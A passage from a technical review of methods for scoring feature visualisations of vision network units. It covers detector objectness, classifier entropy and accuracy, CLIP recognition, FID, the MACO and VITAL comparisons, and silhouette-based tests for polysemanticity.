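where $z_i$ is the network's evidence for an object minus its evidence for background. During training, a box counts as an object if its intersection over union (IoU) with a labelled object is above 0.7, and as background if its IoU with every labelled object is below 0.3. IoU is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The score doesn't name a class, but it still depends on the training labels, because an object that nobody labelled counts as background.

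The original YOLO trained its confidence to equal the probability of an object multiplied by the box's IoU with the true one, so a badly placed box should get a low value even when an object is present. The score for class $c$ is then

$$s_{i,c} = o_i \, P(c \mid \text{obj}),$$

with $o_i$ as the confidence of box $i$. Suppose a visualisation shows a clear but odd animal, with a confidence of 0.9 and class probabilities of 0.4 for "dog", 0.35 for "cat" and less for everything else. The best class score is 0.36, which would fail a threshold of 0.5, although the detector is almost sure that there is an object. For feature visualisations, the confidence is therefore usually the better choice. Not all detectors have one, because some return only class scores.

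Open-vocabulary detectors compare each box with a text prompt. In Grounding DINO (unrelated to the DINO network used for image distances), the score of a box is in essence

$$s_i = \max_j \, \sigma(q_i \cdot t_j),$$

where $q_i$ is the vector for box $i$, $t_j$ is the vector for the $j$th piece of the prompt, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the region proposal network. A researcher can ask for "fox" or "bell pepper" without retraining anything. *Interactive Data Synthesis for Systematic Vision Adaptation via LLMs-AIGCs Collaboration* (2023) used Grounding DINO to label generated images, though such images imitate photographs much more closely than most feature visualisations do. The scores also depend on the prompt. "Object" and "animal" may give different rankings of the same units, so a study needs to fix one prompt for all of them and report it.

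### From boxes to a score for a unit

The procedure is to run the detector on every image in a unit's set, with the software's own threshold set close to zero so that it doesn't discard weak detections. The score of image $x$ is the highest confidence among its boxes,

$$o(x) = \max_i o_i(x).$$

The usual summaries for a unit with $n$ images are the mean of $o(x)$ and the share of images in which $o(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. One summary isn't enough, as two hypothetical units with five images each show.

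| Summary | Unit A: 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | Unit B: 0.26 in all five images |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Median | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.26 |
| Share above 0.5 | 20% | 0% |
| Share above 0.25 | 20% | 100% |

The mean doesn't distinguish the units. A has the higher maximum, but only because of one image, and the maximum can only rise as a researcher adds restarts. A has the larger share of images above a threshold of 0.5, but B has the larger share when the threshold is 0.25. Cao and Johnson count a detection as confident above 0.5, but that is a convention for the detector's ordinary use, and there's no reason to expect it to suit synthetic images. It is safer to set the threshold from control images, for example at the value that only 5 per cent of them exceed.

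None of these summaries shows whether the images contain the same thing. Five confident detections could be five dogs, or a dog, a boat, a clock, a pizza and a chair. The agreement of the labels is therefore a separate number. If $m$ images pass the threshold and $n_c$ of them have class $c$ as the label of their most confident box, the share of pairs with matching labels is

$$L = \frac{\sum_c n_c (n_c - 1)}{m(m-1)}.$$

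Seven images labelled "dog" and three labelled "cat" give (42 + 6)/90, or 0.53. An even split between cats and cars gives 0.44. A study should report $m$ next to $L$, because agreement between two images out of ten is weak evidence of coherence. At a threshold of 0.5, unit A has only one image left, so $L$ is undefined.

$L$ also treats "cat" and "dog" as no more alike than "cat" and "car", and it can be high when no object is present. *Explorations in Texture Learning* (2024) ran a ResNet-50 classifier on images from 47 texture classes and measured the share of each class that the classifier assigned to each ImageNet object. Some textures were strongly associated with particular objects. If a detector makes similar associations, ten images of the same texture could all get the same wrong label.

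### Units that don't respond to whole objects

Many units have consistent images that contain no objects. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) compared the units of a scene classifier with labelled regions of photographs. Units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Units two layers earlier matched 28 object classes, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours, so only 40 per cent of the concepts they matched were objects. These are counts of distinct concepts, not units, but they suggest that low objectness is normal for hidden units even late in a network.

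When Bladon and Bent generated images for a modelled parahippocampal place area, a brain region that responds to scenes and buildings, all five restarts produced straight lines with right angles. They note that the results look like line patterns, not recognisable scenes. A detector would probably find little in them, although the five images agree closely. As with the invented edge detector, a low score should be reported with a measure of similarity.

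Detectors can also fail on objects outside their fixed list of classes. Many are trained on COCO, whose 80 categories include dogs and carrots but not foxes or bell peppers. A perfect picture of a bell pepper has no correct label, and may even get low objectness if the detector learned to treat unlabelled things as background. *Network Dissection* (2017), which scores units against a dictionary of labelled concepts, similarly acknowledges that a unit scores poorly if its concept is missing from the dictionary, however clear that concept is to a person. An open-vocabulary detector can search for other classes, but only if the researcher thinks of the right word.

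The image generator can also determine whether a detector finds an object. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (Wang and Ponce, 2026) optimised images with two generators. DeePSim tends to produce textures and fragments, while BigGAN produces realistic pictures centred on an object. BigGAN tended to give object-like pictures whatever photograph it was used to reconstruct. In convolutional networks, DeePSim's images activated units more strongly than BigGAN's in every layer, including the final layer, which classifies objects. A detector would probably still give the BigGAN images higher objectness scores.

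Wang and Ponce also ran both generators on neurons in monkeys. At one site in a late visual area, DeePSim's final image was a brown curved surface and BigGAN's was a bird-like creature on grass, with a similar curved edge in its neck. The two images drove the site about equally. Objectness would differ greatly between the two sets of images, and the higher-scoring set would suggest that the site responds to birds when it may need only the curve. Scores are comparable between units only if all the images were made with the same generator or penalty.

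### High confidence in unrecognisable images

High scores can also be misleading. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune evolved images of regular patterns, keeping those that raised an image classifier's confidence in some class. Five runs produced many images that people couldn't recognise but the classifier labelled with at least 99.99 per cent confidence. Some repeated one part of an object many times, such as pairs of fox ears. Nguyen et al. argue that this repetition should have lowered the confidence of a classifier that had learned how whole objects fit together.

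These were classifiers, which have to choose a class for every image. A detector can report no objects, and its training data includes large areas of background, so it may reject more of these images. But a high score from a detector doesn't guarantee a recognisable object either. Vondrick and colleagues gave an early warning of this in a study of detectors from before deep learning. They took high-scoring regions where a detector had reported an object that wasn't there, and reconstructed images from the features it had used. The reconstructions looked deceptively like the reported object.

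Cao and Johnson searched directly for images in which a modern detector finds a chosen arrangement of objects. Plain gradient ascent fails because the threshold and the removal of duplicates block the gradient. Their method instead works out the smallest change to the network's raw outputs that would give the desired boxes after thresholding and duplicate removal, then adjusts the image to bring the outputs closer to that target. They repeated this 1,000 times per image, with the same kinds of smoothness penalty as in feature visualisation.

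They did this for 1,000 arrangements taken from COCO photographs and ran several detectors on the results. The scores below are average precision, which ranges from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds the right class in the right place.

| Images made with | Tested with RetinaNet | Tested with Faster R-CNN | Tested with FCOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 91.6 | 59.4 | 61.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 74.6 | 94.8 | 75.1 |
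| FCOS | 56.2 | 54.6 | 95.3 |

Each detector scores highest on the images made with it, by about 20 to 40 points. Even the lowest score, 54.6, is above the roughly 40 that detectors of this type reach on COCO's real photographs. Detectors can therefore score higher on synthetic images than on real photographs, even when they weren't used to make those images.

Many of these images do show recognisable things, such as faces, wheels and windows, so a high score is informative, but it may not require a whole object. When Cao and Johnson optimised images for only the class prediction of Mask R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN, the images showed parts of objects without a clear structure. When they optimised for only the box position, they got blobs with a rough outline. Class confidence alone is therefore weak evidence that an image shows a whole object.

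The problem is worse for larger boxes. Small objects made for a detector had a sensible overall shape, but the largest looked like disconnected parts or patches of texture. To test this on real photographs, Cao and Johnson replaced the texture inside each object's outline and left the background unchanged. The predicted probability fell much more for large objects than for small ones, while the boxes stayed about as accurate or became slightly more accurate.

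Feature visualisations often fill the whole frame, and detectors seem to depend most on texture in such images. A detector might well label an image covered in fur "dog" with high confidence. One way to test for this is to shrink the visualisation, place it on a plain grey canvas and run the detector again. The edge of the pasted square could make it look like an object, such as a framed picture, so the control images need to be shrunk and pasted in the same way.

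As with LPIPS, accidental high scores are more likely when the detector resembles the network being visualised. Many detectors start from a classifier trained on ImageNet, often the same ResNet-50 whose units researchers visualise. A detector with a different architecture and training data is safer to use.

### Repeated fragments and extra objects

Optimisation over pixels tends to scatter copies of a pattern across the image. If an image contains twenty dog faces, a detector may return twenty boxes, and non-maximum suppression won't merge them because they don't overlap. A score that sums confidences or counts boxes would rate this image far above a clear picture of one dog. Using only the most confident box avoids this but hides the repetition, so the number of boxes above the threshold is also worth reporting.

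Duplicate detections have to be removed before counting. *You only look 10647 times* found that a single object usually gives high confidence at one or two positions in YOLO's output, and at four at most, so a count of raw outputs could include the same dog more than once.

Extra boxes can also come from what the detector has learned about scenes. Cao and Johnson optimised images for a single box and class, with no constraint on the rest of the picture, and other objects also appeared. Broccoli appeared near carrots, and a bed and a couch appeared below the dog and the cat. They made 1,000 such images for each class and ran the detector on them. It found people in more than 20 per cent of the images made for "bed", but rarely found beds in the images made for "person". *yolo dreaming*, which applies a similar method to YOLO, also concludes that the detector responds to the composition of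 a scene as well as to single objects.

These extra objects reflect the detector's own biases, since the images were made for it. They still matter when it scores another network's images, because a familiar setting may raise its confidence in an ambiguous shape. For example, a road-like band across the bottom of a visualisation could make the detector more likely to label a vague blob above it as a car. Masking everything outside the highest-scoring box and rerunning the detector would show how much its confidence depends on the surroundings.

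### Control images

Taking the highest of thousands of confidences makes false alarms likely even if each box is reliable. If each of 10,647 boxes independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold on an image without objects, about 65 per cent of such images would have at least one detection. Real boxes overlap and aren't independent, so the true rate has to be measured by running the detector on images whose content is known.

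| Control images | Score expected from a good judge | Fault that an unexpected score exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Low | False alarms from the large number of boxes |
| Phase-scrambled photographs | Low | Responses to natural colours and frequencies alone |
| Photographs of textures | Low | Object labels based on surface pattern |
| Photographs cut into tiles and shuffled | Lower than for the intact photographs | Confidence based on separate parts |
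| Photographs of objects on the class list | High | Wrong settings, such as image size |
| Photographs of objects not on the list | High objectness, unreliable labels | Dependence on the class list |

To scramble a photograph's phase, a researcher splits the image into its frequencies, keeps the strength of each and shifts its phase at random:

$$x' = F^{-1}\big( |F(x)| \, e^{i(\phi + \psi)} \big).$$

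Here $F$ is the Fourier transform, $\phi$ the original phase and $\psi$ the random shift, with matching shifts for paired frequencies so that the result is a real-valued image. Using the same shifts in all three colour channels preserves the relations between colours. The scrambled image has the colours and smoothness of a photograph but no objects. It is an especially good baseline for MACO, which also changes only the phase. If MACO images score no higher than scrambled photographs, the optimisation has added nothing that the detector detects as an object.

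Textures are a harder control than noise. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) ran several ImageNet classifiers on images from 56 texture classes and found that they often assigned an object class with high confidence, although they had not been trained on the textures. Detectors may do better because they can classify a region as background, but Cao and Johnson's results for large objects suggest that they will still mistake some textures for objects. If so, a threshold set on noise alone would be too low.

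Comparing a unit's visualisations with its natural exemplars helps to interpret a low objectness score. If the detector finds dogs in the exemplars but nothing in the visualisations, either the optimiser failed to produce a recognisable dog or fur alone is enough to activate the unit. If it finds nothing in either, the low score is probably due to the unit itself.

That reading assumes that the detector works on synthetic images. Visualisations of output classes that the detector also covers, such as "zebra" or "banana", can test this directly. If people recognise the zebra but the detector misses it, its low scores for hidden units can't count as evidence that their images are incoherent.

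## Classifier scores and distance from natural images

An image made for the "zebra" output of a classifier should show a zebra. Besides using an object detector, a researcher can check this by running a classifier on the image and recording its label and confidence, or by measuring how far the image lies from real photographs of zebras. The papers that introduced MACO and VITAL rely mostly on such scores, which sometimes rank the same methods in opposite orders.

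### Entropy of a classifier's output

A classifier gives each of its $K$ classes a probability $p_c$, and the probabilities add up to 1. The entropy of its output for image $x$ is

$$H(x) = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} p_c \log_2 p_c ,$$

measured in bits. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 K$, when all classes are equally likely. With four classes:

| Class probabilities | Entropy in bits |
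|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2 |

Low entropy counts as coherence because it means the classifier assigns most of the probability to one class. The score needs no intended class, so it also works for hidden units, but it can badly underrate them. If a unit responds to dog fur and its images divide the probability evenly among 100 breeds, the entropy is 6.6 bits, out of a possible 10 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The evolved patterns that a classifier labelled with 99.99 per cent confidence, however, have an entropy close to zero, so they score as coherent. The mean entropy of a set also doesn't reflect differences between its images. If the classifier is certain that five images are cats and five are cars, their mean entropy is zero, but averaging the ten lists of probabilities first gives an entropy of 1 bit.

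Very low entropy isn't typical of real photographs. Görgün and colleagues list the two highest class probabilities that a ResNet50 gave for each of several tiger pictures. Counting only those two, the entropy is about 0.58 bits for both the VITAL image and the ImageNet photograph, for which the network gave "tiger cat" a small probability. It is only 0.015 bits for an image from DeepInversion, an older method, so this score rates that image as more coherent than the photograph.

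### Activation and entropy for groups of units

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, used entropy to study whether a network contains groups of units that each do a recognisable part of the work. To find candidate groups, they treated the network as a graph with units as nodes, and based the strength of each link on either the network's weights or the correlation between the two units' activations. A clustering algorithm then divided the graph into tightly linked groups, which they split by layer.

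For each group of units, they optimised one image to maximise the sum of the absolute values of the units' activations, and the total reached is the activation score. If one image can strongly affect the whole group, the units probably respond to related things. However, because the score uses absolute values, a strongly suppressed unit counts as much as a strongly excited one. The second score was the entropy of the network's output for the image. "Coherence" here describes a group of units that share one image, rather than a set of images for one unit.

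Neither score means much alone, since a larger group will usually have a larger total. The team therefore compared every group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. If $x$ is a group's score and $\mu$ the mean score of its random groups, the effect measure is the average of

$$\frac{2x}{x + \mu}$$

over all groups. It equals 1 when the groups found by clustering score the same as random ones, and 1.05 means that they score about 10 per cent higher.

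| Network and dataset | Activation score (above 1 is coherent) | Output entropy (below 1 is coherent) |
|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST digits | 1.003 to 1.026 | 0.931 to 1.105 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST digits | 0.925 to 1.004 | 0.970 to 1.026 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, groups from weights | 0.871 and 1.013 | 1.124 and 0.992 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, groups from activations | 1.327 and 1.379 | 0.950 and 0.930 |
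| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.043 to 1.076 | 0.991 to 1.001 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.046 to 1.099 | 0.996 to 1.004 |

The highest activation effect, 1.379, corresponds to roughly twice the score of random groups. It comes from a clustering that grouped units with correlated activations, so some advantage was almost guaranteed. That can't be the whole explanation, because in both ImageNet networks the highest effect came from a clustering that used only the weights.

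Averages can also hide a few very coherent groups. The team ranked each group against its random controls and combined the ranks into a second statistic, which should be about 0.98 if clustering does no better than chance. For one weight-based clustering of the CIFAR-10 network, this statistic was 1.46 even though the average effect was only 0.871, because some groups ranked unusually high while the typical group did worse than chance.

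Output entropy showed almost no reliable effect. Hod and colleagues conclude that the groups share features of the input but don't serve particular classes. The entropy result only weakly supports this, because they optimised the images directly over pixels without a smoothness penalty, and a classifier's output for such images is hard to interpret. A separate test without synthetic images is more convincing. They switched off each group and measured the loss of accuracy for every class, and the loss was no more concentrated on particular classes than it was for random groups.

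### Recognition of the intended class

For an output unit, the researcher can count how often a classifier gives the right label:

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_c p_c(x_i) = c_i\big],$$

where $c_i$ is the class for which image $x_i$ was made. The judge may be the subject network itself or, as in MACO's transferability test, another classifier.

The subject network does not always recognise an image optimised for one of its own classes. Activation maximisation raises the class's logit, its raw score before the network turns scores into probabilities, but other logits can rise further. In a test by Görgün and colleagues, ResNet50 correctly classified only 29 per cent of the MACO images made for it. It labelled one made for "Maltese dog" as a silky terrier, and "coral reef" had the second-highest score.

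CLIP can do the same test without having been trained on the list of classes. As *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes, a researcher turns each class name into a text vector and picks the class whose vector is closest to the image's:

$$\hat{c}(x) = \arg\max_c \frac{f(x) \cdot t_c}{\lVert f(x) \rVert \, \lVert t_c \rVert}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is CLIP's vector for the image and $t_c$ is the text vector for class $c$. This is called zero-shot recognition. The wording affects the result, so Görgün and colleagues put each class name into 80 phrases from CLIP's public code repository, such as "a photo of a zebra", and averaged their vectors. CLIP scores also need a reference level, because CLIP recognised only 69 per cent of even the ImageNet photographs that ResNet50 classified correctly. A visualisation method therefore can't be expected to approach 100 per cent.

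Synthetic images can score higher than photographs. CLIP recognised 68 per cent of the VITAL images made for a vision transformer, ViT-L-16, compared with 65 per cent of the corresponding photographs. The VITAL images may just be more typical of the class, without the odd angles and cluttered backgrounds of real photographs, and aren't necessarily better pictures of it.

### Plausibility and FID

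Other scores skip the label and compare the images with real ones. Fel and colleagues call the first of these plausibility. It measures how far a visualisation is from photographs of its class, using the activations in a network's intermediate layers. With a single nearest neighbour, it can be written as

$$P(x) = \min_{r \in R_c} \lVert h(x) - h(r) \rVert_2 ,$$

where $R_c$ is the set of photographs and $h$ the list of activations. Despite the name, lower is better.

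The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares two sets of images instead. Let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of the visualisations' features, and $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ those of the real photographs. Then

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu - \mu_r \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma + \Sigma_r - 2(\Sigma \Sigma_r)^{1/2}\big),$$

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. For a single feature with standard deviations $\sigma$ and $\sigma_r$, this is just $(\mu - \mu_r)^2 + (\sigma - \sigma_r)^2$. Suppose that real photographs have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Ten copies of one perfectly average image have a mean of 5 and no spread, so their FID is 4. A set with a mean of 6 and the right spread has an FID of 1. FID therefore combines naturalness with diversity, and a poor value doesn't show which is at fault.

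FID also depends on the scale of the features, so making every feature ten times as large makes FID a hundred times as large. It tends to be too high for small samples, so it is unsuitable for the ten images of a single unit. The variety in Fel and colleagues' set of 500 visualisations is between classes, not among one unit's images.

### MACO's scores and ablation

The comparison covers MACO, the 2017 Fourier method and CBR, which optimises pixels directly. It uses FID computed from the features of Inception v3, a widely used classifier. Lower scores are better throughout.

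| Score and method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility, MACO | 1473 | 1097 | 1248 |
| Plausibility, Fourier | 1815 | 1817 | 1837 |
| Plausibility, CBR | 1866 | 1920 | 1933 |
| FID, MACO | 230.68 | 241.68 | 312.66 |
| FID, Fourier | 250.25 | 257.81 | 318.15 |
| FID, CBR | 247.12 | 268.59 | 346.41 |

MACO has the best value in every column. Its plausibility score is 19 to 40 per cent lower than the Fourier method's, but its FID is only 2 to 8 per cent lower. On FlexiViT, the Fourier method has a better plausibility score than CBR but a worse FID. Measuring the FID between 500 real photographs and another sample of real photographs would show how much sample size contributes to these large FID values.

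In an ablation on FlexiViT, Fel and colleagues removed MACO's components one after another and also recorded the average logit. One component, a transparency mask, hides the areas that the optimisation hardly used.

| Version | Plausibility | FID | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MACO | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| Without the mask | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| Also without random crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
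| Also without added noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier method | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier method without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

For both methods, the versions that produce the most natural images reach the lowest logits. Naturalness and high logits don't always conflict, since full MACO does better than the full Fourier method on all three measures. Some of the increase in logit without cropping may also occur simply because the optimiser then directly maximises the logit of the whole image. With cropping, it works on random parts that cover about a quarter of the image on average.

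Only values from the same experiment are safe to compare. FlexiViT's plausibility under MACO is 1473 in the comparison of methods but 572 in the ablation, and Fel and colleagues don't explain the difference in their main text.

Zhou and colleagues point out that if naturalness is the only goal, the images become generic and unrelated to the feature. A random sample of real photographs would have an excellent FID but provide no information about any unit.

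### How VITAL matches real images

VITAL gives up maximisation and makes the activations of the synthetic image resemble those of real ones. For an output class, Görgün and colleagues take 50 photographs of the class and record each channel's activation at every position. They sort these values for each photograph and average the sorted lists. The optimiser then changes the image until its own sorted activations are close to that average. For a channel with $P$ positions, the loss is

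$$L = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{k=1}^{P} \big(z_{(k)} - \bar{r}_{(k)}\big)^2 ,$$

where $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$th smallest activation in the synthetic image and $\bar{r}_{(k)}$ the average $k$th smallest in the photographs.

Suppose a channel has three positions, with activations of 3, 9 and 1, and the sorted activations for the photographs average 0, 2 and 4. Sorting the channel's activations gives 1, 3 and 9, so the loss is (1 + 1 + 25)/3 = 9. Nearly all of it comes from the activation of 9, which is too high compared with the photographs' 4. The loss therefore discourages the repeated patterns that activation maximisation tends to produce, because they cause more high activations than a photograph would. Sorting discards position, which may be why VITAL still has trouble with objects that have complicated layouts, such as an ambulance.

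Hidden units don't correspond to classes, so VITAL uses the 50 image patches that activate the unit most, each from a different photograph. It also weights each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much that activation contributes to the unit's response. Without this weighting, the visualisation for a unit that detects birds' beaks might include grass, because many photographs of birds do.

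### VITAL's scores compared

Görgün and colleagues made three images per ImageNet class with each method and scored them in several ways. According to the main text, the FID features come from ResNet50, but for most networks its FID values match an appendix column that appears to use the subject network's own features. The appendix includes both sets of values. In the table below, accuracy is the percentage of images that the subject network classified correctly, and CLIP is the percentage that CLIP classified correctly. PII (Plug-In Inversion) is a method that relies on image augmentations.

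| Subject network | Method | Accuracy | FID, ResNet50 features | FID, subject's features | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Fourier | 21.30 | 422.44 | 422.44 | 6.73 |
| | MACO | 29.43 | 360.74 | 360.74 | 12.87 |
| | DeepInversion | 100.00 | 35.76 | 35.76 | 29.90 |
| | VITAL | 99.90 | 58.79 | 58.79 | 66.62 |
| ConvNeXt | Fourier | 60.07 | 453.91 | 59.60 | 2.77 |
| | MACO | 66.07 | 369.64 | 62.55 | 7.20 |
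| | PII | 100.00 | 405.50 | 92.37 | 1.97 |
| | VITAL | 99.97 | 88.63 | 3.92 | 63.53 |
| DenseNet121 | Fourier | 15.53 | 409.89 | 1.63 | 4.87 |
| | MACO | 9.20 | 418.60 | 1.80 | 9.33 |
| | DeepInversion | 100.00 | 93.26 | 0.20 | 10.00 |
| | VITAL | 99.93 | 79.40 | 0.27 | 58.70 |
| ViT-L-32 | Fourier | 17.03 | 331.86 | 1983.09 | 10.30 |
| | MACO | 24.87 | 280.77 | 2318.90 | 17.53 |
| | VITAL | 89.60 | 174.31 | 147.33 | 55.97 |

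On ResNet50, DeepInversion and VITAL have similar accuracy. DeepInversion has the better FID, at 35.76 against 58.79, but CLIP correctly classifies more than twice as many of VITAL's images. The DenseNet121 results help to explain this conflict. DeepInversion has the lower FID there when FID is computed with DenseNet121's features, but VITAL does better with ResNet50's. DeepInversion optimises images using the logits and feature statistics of the network being visualised, so it seems to do best when the same network is used to evaluate them. Görgün and colleagues also plotted ResNet50's features for five dog breeds. DeepInversion's images fell among the real photographs of the right breed, but the team found it hard to see a dog in them.

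PII on ConvNeXt is an even clearer warning about accuracy. The subject network recognised every image, while CLIP recognised 2 per cent.

When FID is computed with features from the network being visualised, MACO scores 1.80 on DenseNet121 and 2,318.90 on ViT-L-32. With ResNet50's features the order reverses, to 418.60 on DenseNet121 and 280.77 on ViT-L-32, so the first gap doesn't mean that the DenseNet121 images are a thousand times more natural. The choice of features can also change the ranking of methods within one network, as it does for the Fourier method and MACO on both ConvNeXt and ViT-L-32. An FID for feature visualisations therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which network and layer supplied the features.

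Görgün and colleagues also changed the number of reference photographs VITAL used for ResNet50 in one experiment, and added some from outside the class in another.

| Reference photographs | Accuracy | FID | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of the class | 99.47 | 40.30 | 57.60 |
| 50 of the class | 99.90 | 58.79 | 66.62 |
| 100 of the class | 99.77 | 59.28 | 65.67 |
| 5 from outside the class added | 99.97 | 72.73 | 61.03 |
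| 20 from outside the class added | 99.93 | 113.30 | 47.30 |

Using fewer photographs improves FID but makes the images harder for CLIP to recognise. Perhaps averaging over many photographs reduces variety, which worsens FID, but leaves a more typical picture of the class. The last two rows matter more for faithfulness, because the images became less natural and less recognisable even though the network and its output unit stayed the same and accuracy hardly changed. Some of what a VITAL image shows must therefore come from the reference photographs rather than the unit.

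People's impressions don't always match these scores. The team found MACO's images more readable at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels than at 224 by 224, but on ResNet50 the larger images did worse on every score. Accuracy fell from 29 to 2 per cent and CLIP recognition from 13 to under 2. The readability finding was only the team's own impression, and the scoring models may handle large images badly.

### What each score rewards by construction

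All of these scores can improve for reasons unrelated to the unit.

| Score | Information required | What can improve it whatever the unit responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Output entropy | None beyond a classifier | Any pattern that triggers one class strongly |
| Accuracy on the subject network | The intended class | Optimising the same network's class probabilities |
| CLIP recognition | The name of the class | Typical content from reference photographs or an image generator |
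| Plausibility and FID | Real photographs of the class | A learned generator, natural frequencies or matched features |

Fel and colleagues point out that a learned generator keeps every image close to real photographs, which automatically lowers FID. The same objection applies less strongly to MACO, which fixes the frequency strengths, and more strongly to VITAL, which directly matches the features of real images. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that FID is aligned with VITAL's objective. CLIP scores give a fairer comparison because none of the methods optimised against CLIP, although VITAL still had the advantage of using photographs of the class.

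### Scores for hidden units

All these scores except entropy need a class, so they don't apply directly to hidden units. A researcher could compute plausibility against a unit's natural exemplars rather than photographs of a class. Görgün and colleagues instead adapted two scores from *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024), a method for testing written descriptions of units. To test whether a unit detects submarines, for example, CoSy generates pictures of submarines with a text-to-image model and checks whether they activate the unit more than photographs of random things do.

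Let $B$ be the unit's activations on $m$ synthetic images and $A$ its activations on $n$ control images, with means $\bar{b}$ and $\bar{a}$. The two scores are

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{b \in B} \mathbf{1}[a < b], \qquad \text{MAD} = \frac{\bar{b} - \bar{a}}{s_A},$$

where $s_A$ is the standard deviation of the control activations. AUC is the share of pairs in which the synthetic image activates the unit more, and MAD (mean activation difference) measures by how much. If three synthetic images have activations of 4, 6 and 9 and two control images have 5 and 7, the synthetic image wins in three of the six pairs, so AUC is 0.5. MAD is (6.33 − 6)/1.41, or 0.24. Both scores are still in use, for instance in *LINE* (2026), which generates descriptions of units with a language model.

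Kopf and colleagues tested the scores on output units, where the correct description is known. For ResNet18, the average AUC was 0.98 for correct descriptions and 0.47 for random ones. These results don't apply to the VITAL paper, because Görgün and colleagues replaced both sets of images. They used three visualisations per unit as the synthetic images and the 50 real images that activated the unit most as the controls. With these controls, an AUC of 0.5 means that the visualisations activate the unit about as much as those 50 images do.

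| Method | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| MACO | 0.26 | −0.97 |
| VITAL | 0.56 | 0.16 |

These are averages over 90 hidden units in ResNet50. In most pairs, the Fourier and MACO images activated the unit less than the photograph did, even though both methods try to maximise activation. Their penalties and transformations presumably account for the shortfall. VITAL's AUC is close to 0.5 and its MAD close to zero, which is roughly what a method should get if it reproduces the activations of strongly activating photographs. Its reference patches come from the same kind of images as the controls, so this result partly confirms that the matching worked.

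Both scores depend only on how strongly the unit responds, so they measure neither coherence nor diversity. Static that excites the unit could have an AUC of 1, and three identical images score the same as three different ones with equal activations.

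## Telling one varied feature from several unrelated ones

As the cat-and-car unit showed, you can't tell from average distance whether a unit's images vary around one theme or fall into separate groups. In a smaller example, four images form two pairs, with a distance of 0.30 within each pair and 0.70 between images from different pairs. The mean of the six distances is (2 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.70)/6, or 0.567. Four images that are all 0.567 apart have the same mean. The paired images might be two cats and two cars from a polysemantic unit, while the evenly spaced ones might show a dog's face from four angles and come from a multifaceted unit.

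The two sets differ only in how the distances are arranged, so several methods look for groups of similar images. They turn each image into a vector, cluster the vectors, measure how far apart the clusters are, and sometimes check whether the clusters differ in meaning. Researchers developed these methods mainly for natural exemplars, usually cropped to the patch that activates the unit, so some parts need adapting for feature visualisations.

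### The silhouette score and its null distribution

The usual measure of separation is the silhouette score. For image $i$, let $w_i$ be its mean distance to the other images in its own cluster, and $b_i$ its mean distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. Then

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - w_i}{\max(w_i, b_i)},$$

and the score of the set is the mean of $s_i$. It runs from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means tight, distant clusters, and a negative value means that an image lies closer to another cluster than to its own. In the two-pairs set every image has $w_i = 0.30$ and $b_i = 0.70$, so the score is 0.40/0.70, or 0.57. In the evenly spaced set both distances are 0.567 however one pairs the images, so the score is 0.

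A researcher can use the same score to choose the number of clusters, by clustering the images into two groups, then three, then four, and keeping the number with the highest silhouette. This procedure can never give one cluster as the answer, because $b_i$ is undefined without a second cluster.

Images without real groups can also score well. Suppose four pictures show a dog's head turning in equal steps, so that they lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line. Splitting them in the middle gives the outer two a score of 0.60 and the inner two 0.33, for a mean of 0.47. This is not far below the 0.57 of the two real pairs, even though the middle gap is no wider than the others.

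A null distribution shows how high a score can get by chance. For example, a researcher can draw many sets of random points from a single Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real vectors, and cluster each set in the same way. The real score is evidence of groups only if it exceeds nearly all the scores from the random sets.

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use a simpler measure with no null. They always split a unit's exemplars into two clusters, add up the vectors in each to get $v_1$ and $v_2$, and define polysemanticity as

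$$1 - \frac{v_1 \cdot v_2}{\lVert v_1 \rVert \, \lVert v_2 \rVert}.$$

The polysemanticity score tracked how many themes people saw in 20 patches better than the patches' mean similarity did. The two measures can disagree about how clear a network's units are. A ResNet34 trained to distinguish 26 classes had a higher mean similarity than one trained only to tell animals from objects (44.3 against 37.4 per cent), which suggests clearer units, but its polysemanticity was also higher (91.9 against 85.3 per cent), which suggests the opposite. Without a null for comparison, however, we can't tell how much of a figure like 91.9 per cent comes from forcing every unit into two clusters.

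### The Polysemanticity Index

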